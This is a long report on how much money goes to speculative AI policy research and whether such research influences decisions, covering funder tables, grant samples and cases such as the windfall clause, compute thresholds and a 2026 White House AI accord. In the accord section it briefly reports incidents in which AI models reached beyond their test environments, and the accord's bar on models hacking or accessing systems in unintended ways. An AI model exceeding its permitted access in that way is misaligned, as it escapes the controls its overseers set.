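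Whether speculative scenarios serve the AI industry depends on the policy they are used to support. Fear of a future catastrophe helps large companies argue for an antitrust exemption, but it also strengthens the case for audits and licences that many of them would rather avoid. Companies can also benefit from doubt about the scenarios if it delays regulation. We therefore can't judge whether a scenario is likely from the companies' interests, though those interests are a good reason to check who paid for the research.

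The strongest part of this objection is about who chooses the questions, and faster AI progress makes it more pressing. Economists can calculate what a universal payment would cost, but they can't decide for other people whether living on one is acceptable. A funder could address part of Humanity AI's concern and still support research on the future by involving workers and other affected groups before researchers settle on a project's questions.

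## How much of this research is already funded

Nobody publishes a total for policy research on transformative AI, or for the speculative part of it. A rough estimate is that specialist AI-risk funders spent $50 million to $160 million on policy research in 2025, of which $1 million to $36 million went to speculative work. The ranges are wide because funders sort their grants by cause and seldom say which ones paid for policy research.

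### What specialist funders give

The most complete list of specialist funders is Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026. The table summarizes its figures for AI safety, a category that includes technical research, training and advocacy as well as policy research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
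| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The 2026 column is mostly forecasts, and some money appears in it twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. The 2025 total is probably somewhat low, since Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months but publishes no yearly figures. Even so, specialist funding seems to have roughly tripled in a year.

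Coefficient Giving made up 72 per cent of the 2025 total, so the estimate depends mainly on how much it spends on policy research, which can't be worked out from its published figures. Its public database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025. But its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million that year for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and supporting new organisations) alone, up from $168 million in 2024 and on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. That is about $27 million more than the database total, so subtracting one figure from the other can't show how much went to policy research.

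The database is evidently incomplete. Manifund found that it also lacks Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026 for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

### A sample of 88 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations worth $34.3 million, all funded by Jaan Tallinn. The list is detailed enough for a rough classification, but nearly all the recommendations are for general support, so it shows who received money and not what they spent it on.

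The table therefore assigns each organisation's whole amount to its main kind of work. Policy research here includes scenario studies that aim to inform policy. The last row includes biosecurity, forecasting, longevity and a few organisations whose work is hard to classify.

| Main work | Recommendations | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | 21 | $9.8 million | 29% |
| Advocacy, journalism and support for whistleblowers | 12 | $7.6 million | 22% |
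| Technical research on AI | 23 | $7.1 million | 21% |
| Training and other support for the field | 11 | $3.7 million | 11% |
| Other | 21 | $6.1 million | 18% |

A fifth of the policy research money went to the AI Futures Project. Without it, the policy share falls to 23 per cent.

An organisation counts as mainly speculative if most of its work concerns AI capabilities or effects that do not yet exist. Three of the 21 policy research organisations meet that test: the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000); Forethought Research ($103,000), which studies how society should handle very rapid AI progress; and Modeling Cooperation ($66,000), which models competition between AI developers. Together they received 6 per cent of the money. Without the AI Futures Project, the share is 0.5 per cent.

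The true share may be higher, because think tanks such as GovAI also do some speculative work. If all 21 organisations had spent all their money on such work, the share would be 29 per cent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also hard to classify, because it both campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI and works on the design of such a halt. It received $1.6 million, and counting that money as speculative policy research instead of advocacy would raise the share from 6 to 11 per cent.

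Counting funding by organisation overstates the share that goes to policy research, because policy institutes also do technical work. In September 2025, Coefficient Giving gave RAND $10 million over three years to develop ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. A count by organisation would treat all of that as policy research.

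Grants are much easier to sort by cause than by whether they are speculative. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the same round and calculated a minimum and a maximum for each cause, because some organisations work on more than one. AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, a difference of less than 10 per cent. The speculative share of the round varies more than twentyfold, depending on how one classifies just two organisations.

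Jason Green-Lowe, who claims that the field neglects advocacy, counted 3.6 researchers per advocate. The split in this round was more even, with $1.30 going to policy research for every dollar that went to advocacy, journalism and whistleblower support. Tallinn is unusually keen on efforts to restrict AI, though, so other funders may well favour research more heavily.

### An estimate for 2025

If every specialist funder had spent 29 per cent of its money on policy research in 2025, that research would have received about $162 million. If each had spent 6 per cent of its money on speculative work, that work would have received about $36 million.

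Those figures are probably too high. The sample covers only about 6 per cent of that year's specialist funding, and Coefficient Giving seems to give a larger share of its money to technical research. Funders also tend to record a grant in the year they make it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. For example, BlueDot's $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025 covers three years.

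Counting people gives a lower estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found about 500 full-time workers at 49 organisations in non-technical AI safety, which includes both policy research and advocacy. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $100 million a year. Green-Lowe's count of American researchers, plus the 64 in Britain he left out, comes to about 266 people, or $53 million a year at the same rate.

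In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, speculative organisations received 22 per cent of the policy research money. Applying that share to $53 million gives about $12 million. So if the round is typical, speculative policy research received between $12 million and $36 million in 2025. If the AI Futures Project's large grant was exceptional, the same two methods give only $1 million to $3 million.

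Even the highest of these figures is about 6 per cent of specialist funding for AI safety in 2025. That is consistent with the claim that speculative policy research is neglected but doesn't prove it, because the share doesn't measure how useful another study would be.

### New calls in 2026

Several funders have since offered money for this kind of work. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million through its call on global health and wellbeing, which may be as much as all speculative policy research received in 2025. The call is separate from its main AI fund, so the AI safety totals above probably don't include it.

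One example project in Coefficient Giving's funding call is a study of how three or four developing countries could raise revenue as wage tax receipts shrink. The study would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and researchers would spend 12 to 18 months comparing value-added tax, taxes on digital services and taxes on capital income in countries with weak tax administrations. The call would also support mobile phone access, cheaper medical trials and advisers inside governments, and Coefficient Giving warns that it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. Research on tax and similar questions may therefore get only a small part of the money.

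Longview Philanthropy's funding call on extreme power concentration offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year but gave no total budget. One of the call's twelve priority areas covers new systems of taxation and redistribution, as well as alternatives to nationalising AI companies. Astralis put about $10 million into its funding call on middle powers.

If a third of Coefficient Giving's minimum and a third of Astralis's budget went to speculative policy research, the total would be nearly $7 million. That is far more than the lowest estimate for 2025 and modestly more than the highest. All three calls closed between July and October 2026, so it's too early to know what research they will produce.

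### Money from other sources

General foundations have begun spending much more on AI, but little of the money is for speculative policy research. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for security problems raised by AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions such as Stanford's Hoover Institution, and planned another $10 million that year.

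The new initiative averages $20 million a year. Governance is one of its three areas, so an equal split would give it less than $7 million a year for all three technologies. The foundation also emphasises practical solutions to near-term problems, so it is more likely to pay for protecting a power grid than for planning an economy without wages.

Humanity AI's $10 million open call excludes projects that are mainly research. fundsforNGOs (2026) reports that the coalition has set aside another $3 million for a programme to improve public understanding of AI governance. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 to the scientists' dialogues on AI safety.

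Government work is harder to count because officials do much of it themselves. When the Government Office for Science writes AI scenarios or the OBR models a falling wage share, the cost comes out of an ordinary staff budget and doesn't appear in any list of grants. Public grants are easier to find, but they mostly support technical research. For example, a joint American programme called AI Forge offers universities about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

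Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks philanthropy is a natural fit to fill this gap. He said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropists can build up a pool of experts whom regulators could later hire. He was talking mainly about technical organisations, but the argument may be even stronger for tax design, because a finance ministry that eventually needs advice on taxing AI capital will have few experts to recruit.

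Universities probably contribute more than their grants suggest, because they also pay academics' salaries. If 50 academics each spent a fifth of their time on speculative policy research, their work would cost about $2 million a year at $200,000 per full-time academic, which is as much as the lower estimates for all specialist funders. Some universities also encourage academics to write for officials. Stanford University's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* (2026) requires each project to produce both a scholarly article and something for policymakers, such as a policy brief.

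AI companies' research programmes are mostly technical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. It supports safety research and independent testing of AI models, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. Google DeepMind joined a newer call worth up to $10 million, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, but that call is for scientific work on how AI agents interact. OpenAI's grants for work on its own industrial policy ideas are an exception. The OpenAI Foundation's planned programme on economic effects could be a much bigger one, though the foundation has no way for outsiders to apply for AI safety money yet.

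### Whether people are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. While recruiting in May 2026, it expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and it extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. It also closed its AI governance call as part of a decision to spend more staff time finding gaps in the field and creating organisations to fill them.

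That makes it harder for a policy researcher with an idea to find funding, even as the total grows. Only six funders in Manifund's table accept general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. They expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. The rest comes from funders that mainly look for projects themselves or issue occasional calls on particular subjects.

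Giving money away may not have to take so much staff time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time evaluators in 2025, who recommended an average of $2.9 million each. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar method, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round with fifteen evaluators. If experienced people can do this in their spare time, Coefficient Giving could presumably hire some of them temporarily.

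Coefficient Giving's staff reply that those evaluators mostly choose among applications already received. It takes far longer to identify a missing organisation, find someone to run it and help that person begin. This explains well why new organisations need a lot of staff time, but not why Coefficient Giving couldn't use temporary evaluators for ordinary applications and so keep a governance call open.

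Coefficient Giving can also decide quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates them.

A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts small projects most. A grantmaker who can investigate 30 grants a year and wants to direct $30 million has to average $1 million per grant. A $200,000 tax study would be one of those 30 grants but use only a fifth of the average amount. The average grant in Coefficient Giving's public database for its main AI fund has grown from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million so far in 2026. Even before its governance call closed, Coefficient Giving preferred that other funders support projects costing less than $200,000 a year.

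Other funders do make grants that small. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and kept its typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000, and BlueDot began making small grants on a large scale in 2026. But demand still seems to exceed the money available. When grantmaking.ai, a new initiative, offered $1 million that summer, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. Most of these may not have been policy research, but people with small projects can't assume that money is plentiful.

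There is also a shortage of founders. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that they and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Their examples included policy development in neglected countries, ways for companies and governments to de-escalate a crisis, and technology to verify international AI treaties. The first two are largely policy research. Turner and Kokotajlo also found the gap in verification technology when they wrote out a pause agreement step by step.

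In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for a new idea and possibly more than $200 million for an organisation that is ready to grow. Project Tailwind may do little for research such as a scholar's year-long study of consumption tax, which doesn't require founding an organisation.

The claim that good applications are rare also depends on the funder's standards. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its most important bets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, so its evaluators evidently found plenty of applications they liked.

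### Why more money may not produce much more research

A field can have plenty of money and still produce too little research if few people can do the work. Suppose 60 researchers work on speculative policy questions at $200,000 each, which costs $12 million a year. Funders double the budget to $24 million, but only 15 more suitable people are available within the year. If funders spend it all on salaries, average pay rises to $320,000 while the number of researchers grows by a quarter.

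Higher pay would attract more people eventually, but economists need time to learn about AI, as AI specialists do to learn public finance. Coefficient Giving similarly considers a dollar now worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. These delays are a reason to spend early, even if the first grants buy less research than they should.

Some research can also be short of money even when total funding is large, because donors give for particular purposes. The $160 million for Resolution can't pay for a study of wage taxes, and a funder that looks only for catastrophic risks will reject that study however much money it has. A grant for related work may help only a little. Epoch AI is receiving $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving, partly for new programmes on the economics of AI, but most of Epoch's work is measurement, not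 policy design.

Much more money may become available. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, the resulting gifts could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to an estimate Smith cites. Berger calculates that spending a tenth of such assets each year would provide around $40 billion annually across all causes. A thousandth of that would give speculative policy research $40 million a year, more than the highest estimate of its funding in 2025.

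At that level, a shortage of capable researchers would limit the work much more than a shortage of money. The quickest way to get more researchers is probably to free people who already know tax, law or political institutions from some of their other duties. Longview's call offers career funding for this, including payments that release academics from teaching.

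## Whether research done in advance gets used

Releasing an economist from teaching is worth the money only if somebody eventually uses what the economist writes. To show that somebody did, we need a dated proposal, a later decision that resembles it, and a document or witness connecting the two. Most claims of influence in AI policy include only the first two.

A decision's resemblance to an earlier paper is weak evidence that the paper influenced it, because researchers have already proposed almost every plausible AI policy. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular paper influenced a decision. The decision would match the paper 90 per cent of the time if it did, and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't, because the idea was common. A match then raises the chance of influence only from 20 to 27 per cent. A match on an unusual detail is much better evidence. If that detail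 would appear by coincidence only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 69 per cent.

Success stories are also a biased sample, because hardly anyone writes the history of a memo that was ignored. There is some bias in the other direction too, since research that leads officials to drop a bad idea produces no law as evidence of its influence. The four AI proposals in the table are all well known, so they probably did better than a typical proposal.

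| Proposal | Who paid for the early work | Wait before adoption | Outcome | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Three philanthropic funders, the European Research Council and OpenAI | Never adopted | No major AI company had signed by 2025 | No adoption to explain |
| Compute thresholds | Authors' employers, including a donor-funded institute and AI companies | Three months | A US order, since revoked, and laws in Europe and California | Moderate |
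| If-then commitments | Donors to a research nonprofit | Months at most | Company policies, since weakened | Strong |
| Outside audits | Authors' employers, including OpenAI | Six years | A voluntary pledge by six companies | Weak |

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extreme profits it earns. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a scale that works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

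If world output is $120 trillion a year, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes $120 billion. At a profit of $1.2 trillion, it owes about $11 billion.

The main argument for the clause is that signing early has a low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion a year from then on. For a company with a 1 per cent chance in 2019 of becoming that successful, they estimate the expected cost of signing at $649 million in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The standard formula for a permanent yearly payment gives about $1.1 billion on the same assumptions, which is still small compared with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year.

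The low expected cost also helps make the clause legal, because American courts judge a company's spending by what its directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when the company was small and eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion.

The proposal had good backing. The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), lists funding from Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Future of Life Institute also promoted the idea on its podcast (Kumar, 2020, *FLI February, 2020 Newsletter*). OpenAI was an obvious candidate to sign as well as a funder, and the report's lead author gave an OpenAI email address.

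Still, no major AI company signed the Windfall Clause. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AABoyles (2020) asked in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* whether one would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters ended up giving it a 1 per cent chance, and the question resolved as No. Green-Lowe later put the clause on his list of orphaned policies.

One likely reason is that nobody had to decide. A company could wait indefinitely without penalty, and being the only one to sign would put it at a disadvantage if its rivals ever became equally profitable. Waiting also undermines the argument for signing, because the promise becomes more expensive as extreme profits become more likely.

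A signed promise might not have lasted anyway. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had an "AGI clause" that could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The two companies scrapped it in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusive rights "in return for certainty". Although the clause was a commercial term rather than a charitable pledge, it shows how companies can bargain away a promise about distant AI once the condition seems close. The windfall clause has some protection against this, because its designers wanted the organisation that distributes the money to be a party to the contract, and that organisation would have a reason to refuse such a deal.

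The idea did influence other research. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way of sharing AI profits, partly because taxes may not be enough. The organisation Windfall Trust probably took its name from one of the three schemes for distributing the money sketched in the 2020 report's appendix. OBR staff cited one of the Trust's papers, so the clause may have helped bring a related question to a government forecaster, even though it failed with companies.

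AI companies have recently made offers that look similar. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) drew more than 400 responses. By July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a plan for leading AI companies to put 5 per cent of their shares into a government-run fund, though Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* described the talks as early and conceptual.

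Anthropic has gone further by pledging 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). That stake is worth up to $50 billion at the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Under the windfall clause, a company would need an annual profit of about $1.4 trillion to owe that much in a year.

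These offers differ from the clause in almost every detail. They involve shares instead of profits and don't depend on a windfall, and Anthropic's fund would sit inside the company. Other factors could also explain them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and faced political pressure over jobs, and the model could have been Alaska, which has long paid residents dividends from a fund built on oil money. OpenAI supported the clause early on, so the clause plausibly had some influence on its plans, but the evidence for this is mostly the resemblance between the two.

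### Compute thresholds

A regulator who wants to cover only the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. One measure is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave 10^26 operations as an example of where rules might start. The co-authors included O'Keefe and other staff of AI companies. GovAI's share of the work depended on philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy.

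In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A match on such a specific number makes influence more likely, but 10^26 was also the first power of ten above the training compute of the largest models then known, so officials could easily have chosen it themselves. If the chance of such a coincidence was 40 per cent, the match in the earlier calculation raises the probability of influence from 20 to only 36 per cent. The co-authors' employers were negotiating voluntary commitments with the White House that summer, and the number could have reached officials in conversation. In that case the researchers influenced the order even if no official read the paper.

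President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but similar thresholds remain in other laws. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. Anyone who drafts a law on advanced AI has to define it, and can reuse a workable definition from an earlier text.

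Some federal oversight has returned too. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gives the government access to powerful models before their release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A draft had allowed 90 days for this review, but after industry objected, the signed version allowed 30. A researcher who had already worked out how long a proper test takes would have been most useful in the few weeks between the draft and the signed order.

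### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer says in advance what it will do if a model shows a particular dangerous capability. The research group ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the approach in 2023 as part of a nonprofit that relied on donations. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September and, in its announcement, credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy.

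This is the best evidence of influence among the four cases, because the organisation that adopted the idea said where it came from. The idea was also adopted with hardly any delay. ARC Evals worked directly with a company that already wanted a policy and had the authority to adopt one immediately.

Anthropic could also change the policy alone, because no outsider had the power to enforce it. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate with Microsoft to remove the AGI clause. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic published an overhauled policy that no longer promised to pause development on safety grounds. The promise had lasted less than three years. Researchers who design such commitments could therefore do more good by working out who should be able to enforce them than by refining the list of dangerous capabilities.

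### Outside audits and the White House accord

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage (then at OpenAI), Shahar Avin and many co-authors, called for a task force to study how to conduct and pay for third-party audits of AI systems. More than six years later, on 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that includes an outside audit.

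The accord has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

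Each layer resembles something AI governance researchers had recommended, but the reported history of the accord suggests that it did not come from their work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed concerns about AI regulation with the Speaker of the House when they sat together at a state dinner. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the conversation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent other executives a draft, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). The process took about a week.

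Zuckerberg or his staff may have borrowed from AI governance research, but they didn't need to. Large companies listed on American stock exchanges already have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee for their accounts, and an executive could have adapted that structure to AI. At least one signatory also had part of it in place. By the end of 2024, the answer to another Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), was yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

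The accord requires that models not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, and this requirement has the clearest cause of any part of the accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. So a crisis seems to have produced both the political interest and some of the accord's content.

The agreement also leaves out much of what makes an audit useful. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). In December the six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

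Research on audits may therefore be more useful after the accord than it was before. The companies have to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and somebody has to decide what auditors should test and how much access they need. A research group with a good answer could influence those choices even if it played no part in the decision to require audits.

### Ready-made plans in a crisis

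The usual theory of why old proposals suddenly become useful comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers working on health and transport in Washington. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists develop and refine proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion.

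A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring problems, proposals and politics together. It usually closes quickly, so specialists rarely have time to develop a proposal from scratch. Kingdon also found that researchers had more influence over which solutions officials considered than over which problems they took up. On this theory, an economist probably can't make Congress care about falling wage-tax revenue, but can affect how it responds if it takes up the issue.

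gabsherm uses the 2008 rescue of American banks as an example. In that account, the terms of the rescue came largely from a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This seems to merge two documents. In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page memo known as "Break the Glass" about what to do if the banking system began to fail. Their main option was for the government to buy mortgage-related assets from banks. The three-page document was a bill that the Treasury sent to Congress in September, days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, asking for $700 billion to buy such assets.

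The early work shaped the request, but Congress expanded the bill to more than a hundred pages, adding oversight and limits on executive pay, and passed it on 3 October after the House had initially rejected it. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury changed course and announced that it would put up to $250 billion into bank shares, an approach that had been an alternative in the April memo. It could do this because the law let the Treasury secretary buy almost any financial instrument he considered necessary.

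The bank rescue therefore supports only part of the claim that governments adopt ready-made plans in a crisis. Having a plan helped the Treasury set the terms of the debate within days, but the government soon abandoned the plan's main idea. The list of alternatives and the broad legal power were more useful. For AI, this suggests that research comparing several responses and drafting flexible powers would be more useful than research perfecting one response.

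Another of gabsherm's examples involves more people from outside government. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations took effect within about five years. But Congress had created the commission, and its two chairs were sitting members who could introduce its recommendations as bills themselves.

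As gabsherm acknowledges, the successful proposals in these cases all depended on relationships inside government. They are therefore weak evidence on whether an outside think tank could have succeeded with an equally good paper. Outsiders can build such relationships by taking government jobs. Swagel, for example, worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, before he joined the Treasury. A funder might therefore get more use out of a tax study by also helping its author spend a year in a finance ministry.

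### What experiments show

Case studies can't show how often officials use research, but a few researchers have tested this directly. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told randomly selected mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. These mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than those of mayors who weren't told. The experiment avoids the main problem with the AI cases because the two groups of mayors differed only by chance beforehand.

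Research can change policy simply by reaching the right official. This is easier with a policy like reminder letters, which a mayor can send cheaply and without a new law, and which researchers have already shown to work. A plan for taxing AI capital has none of these advantages. Telling officials about speculative research would probably have a much smaller effect, at least until the scenario began to happen.

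Even officials who help to produce good evidence often don't act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of better-worded letters and similar messages. The cities adopted the tested version after 27 per cent of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial, in which case staff only had to change the wording.

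The same thing may explain why the OBR included research on falling wages in its regular report on fiscal risks, while there was no existing process for considering the windfall clause. Before paying for a study, a funder could ask which regular report, budget or review might include the results, and when it is next due.

### Learning by playing

Some research reaches decision-makers through experience instead of reading. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. Players usually form four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and allocates its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the consequences. According to davekasten's checklist memo, officials in a crisis rely on prior experience, which the game could give them.

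*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Companies in the games tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams constantly stole each other's models and secrets. Governments reacted slowly, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

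These lessons come from the three facilitators, who also helped design the game. The paper doesn't measure what players learned. An independent colleague led the facilitators through a structured discussion, but they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also decide what happens after each move, so the results partly reflect their existing beliefs. If players repeatedly see a race end in war, they may be learning the facilitators' view of races.

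The facilitators did change some of their own views. They became more worried that fear of losing an AI race could start a war, and more interested in agreements that would guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also came to favour proposals that would work across many possible events, much as the Centre for Future Generations did with its five scenarios.

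Most of the players would not be making decisions in a crisis. Four of the games were for AI companies and seven for think tanks or other nonprofits, while many of the rest were for students and trainees. None of the named categories is a government department. In at least 25 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The game may still influence policy if some players later become officials, but that could take years and would be very hard to trace.

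In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on published research on governing advanced AI. Players can now try out researchers' proposals under pressure and see which ones other teams accept. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these newer games out of their analysis, so it doesn't show whether players remember the proposals. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officials to play the game or read a briefing on the same policies, then giving both groups an unfamiliar crisis exercise six months later.

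## Why its value is hard to show to a funder

An experiment like that could show what officials remember from a game, but a funder also wants to know whether remembering it will ever be useful. With speculative research, that depends on events that may not happen. Suppose a funder pays $1 million for a plan to replace the revenue a government would lose if wages collapsed. If wages hold up, no government will need the plan, and the funder will never find out whether it would have worked.

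If wages do fall, an official still has to find the plan, trust it and update it for the current tax system, and then a government has to adopt it. By then many other people will have worked on the same problem. A finance minister might get the idea from an adviser who read three papers and attended a workshop. Each paper's author and the workshop's organiser could reasonably claim that the reform wouldn't have happened without them. If all four claim the whole benefit of a reform worth $2 billion, they will report a total of $8 billion to their funders.

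The results also tend to arrive too late to help with the next funding decision. Six years passed between the 2020 proposal for outside audits of AI systems and the White House accord that included one. A funder deciding after two years whether to renew support for that work would have had only papers, talks and meetings to judge it by.

Researchers sometimes know they influenced a decision but can't publicly say how. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote in a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but he couldn't publish most of the details. Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said in 2022 that nearly all its policy applicants asked it not to publish an account of their grant. A funder can phone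 the officials involved to check, but other donors have to take that funder's word.

Funding unusual subjects can also take more than money. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who set up the foundation Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, has worried that research on whether AI systems could have minds encourages people to see AI safety as a fear of conscious machines, as in the Terminator films. When readers reduced this to a concern about public relations, he objected that explaining and defending such grants also takes energy. He would like more donors to share that work.

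### A back-of-the-envelope calculation

A back-of-the-envelope calculation is a rough estimate made by multiplying a few guessed quantities. The inputs here are illustrative and don't describe any real project:

- The project costs $1 million.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that its scenario occurs.
- If the scenario occurs, there is a 30 per cent chance that a relevant decision arises.
- If the decision arises, there is a 1 per cent chance that the project improves it.

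The chance of a better decision is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.06 per cent. The project therefore breaks even if the better decision is worth $1 million ÷ 0.0006, or about $1.7 billion. Only the last probability changes in the table.

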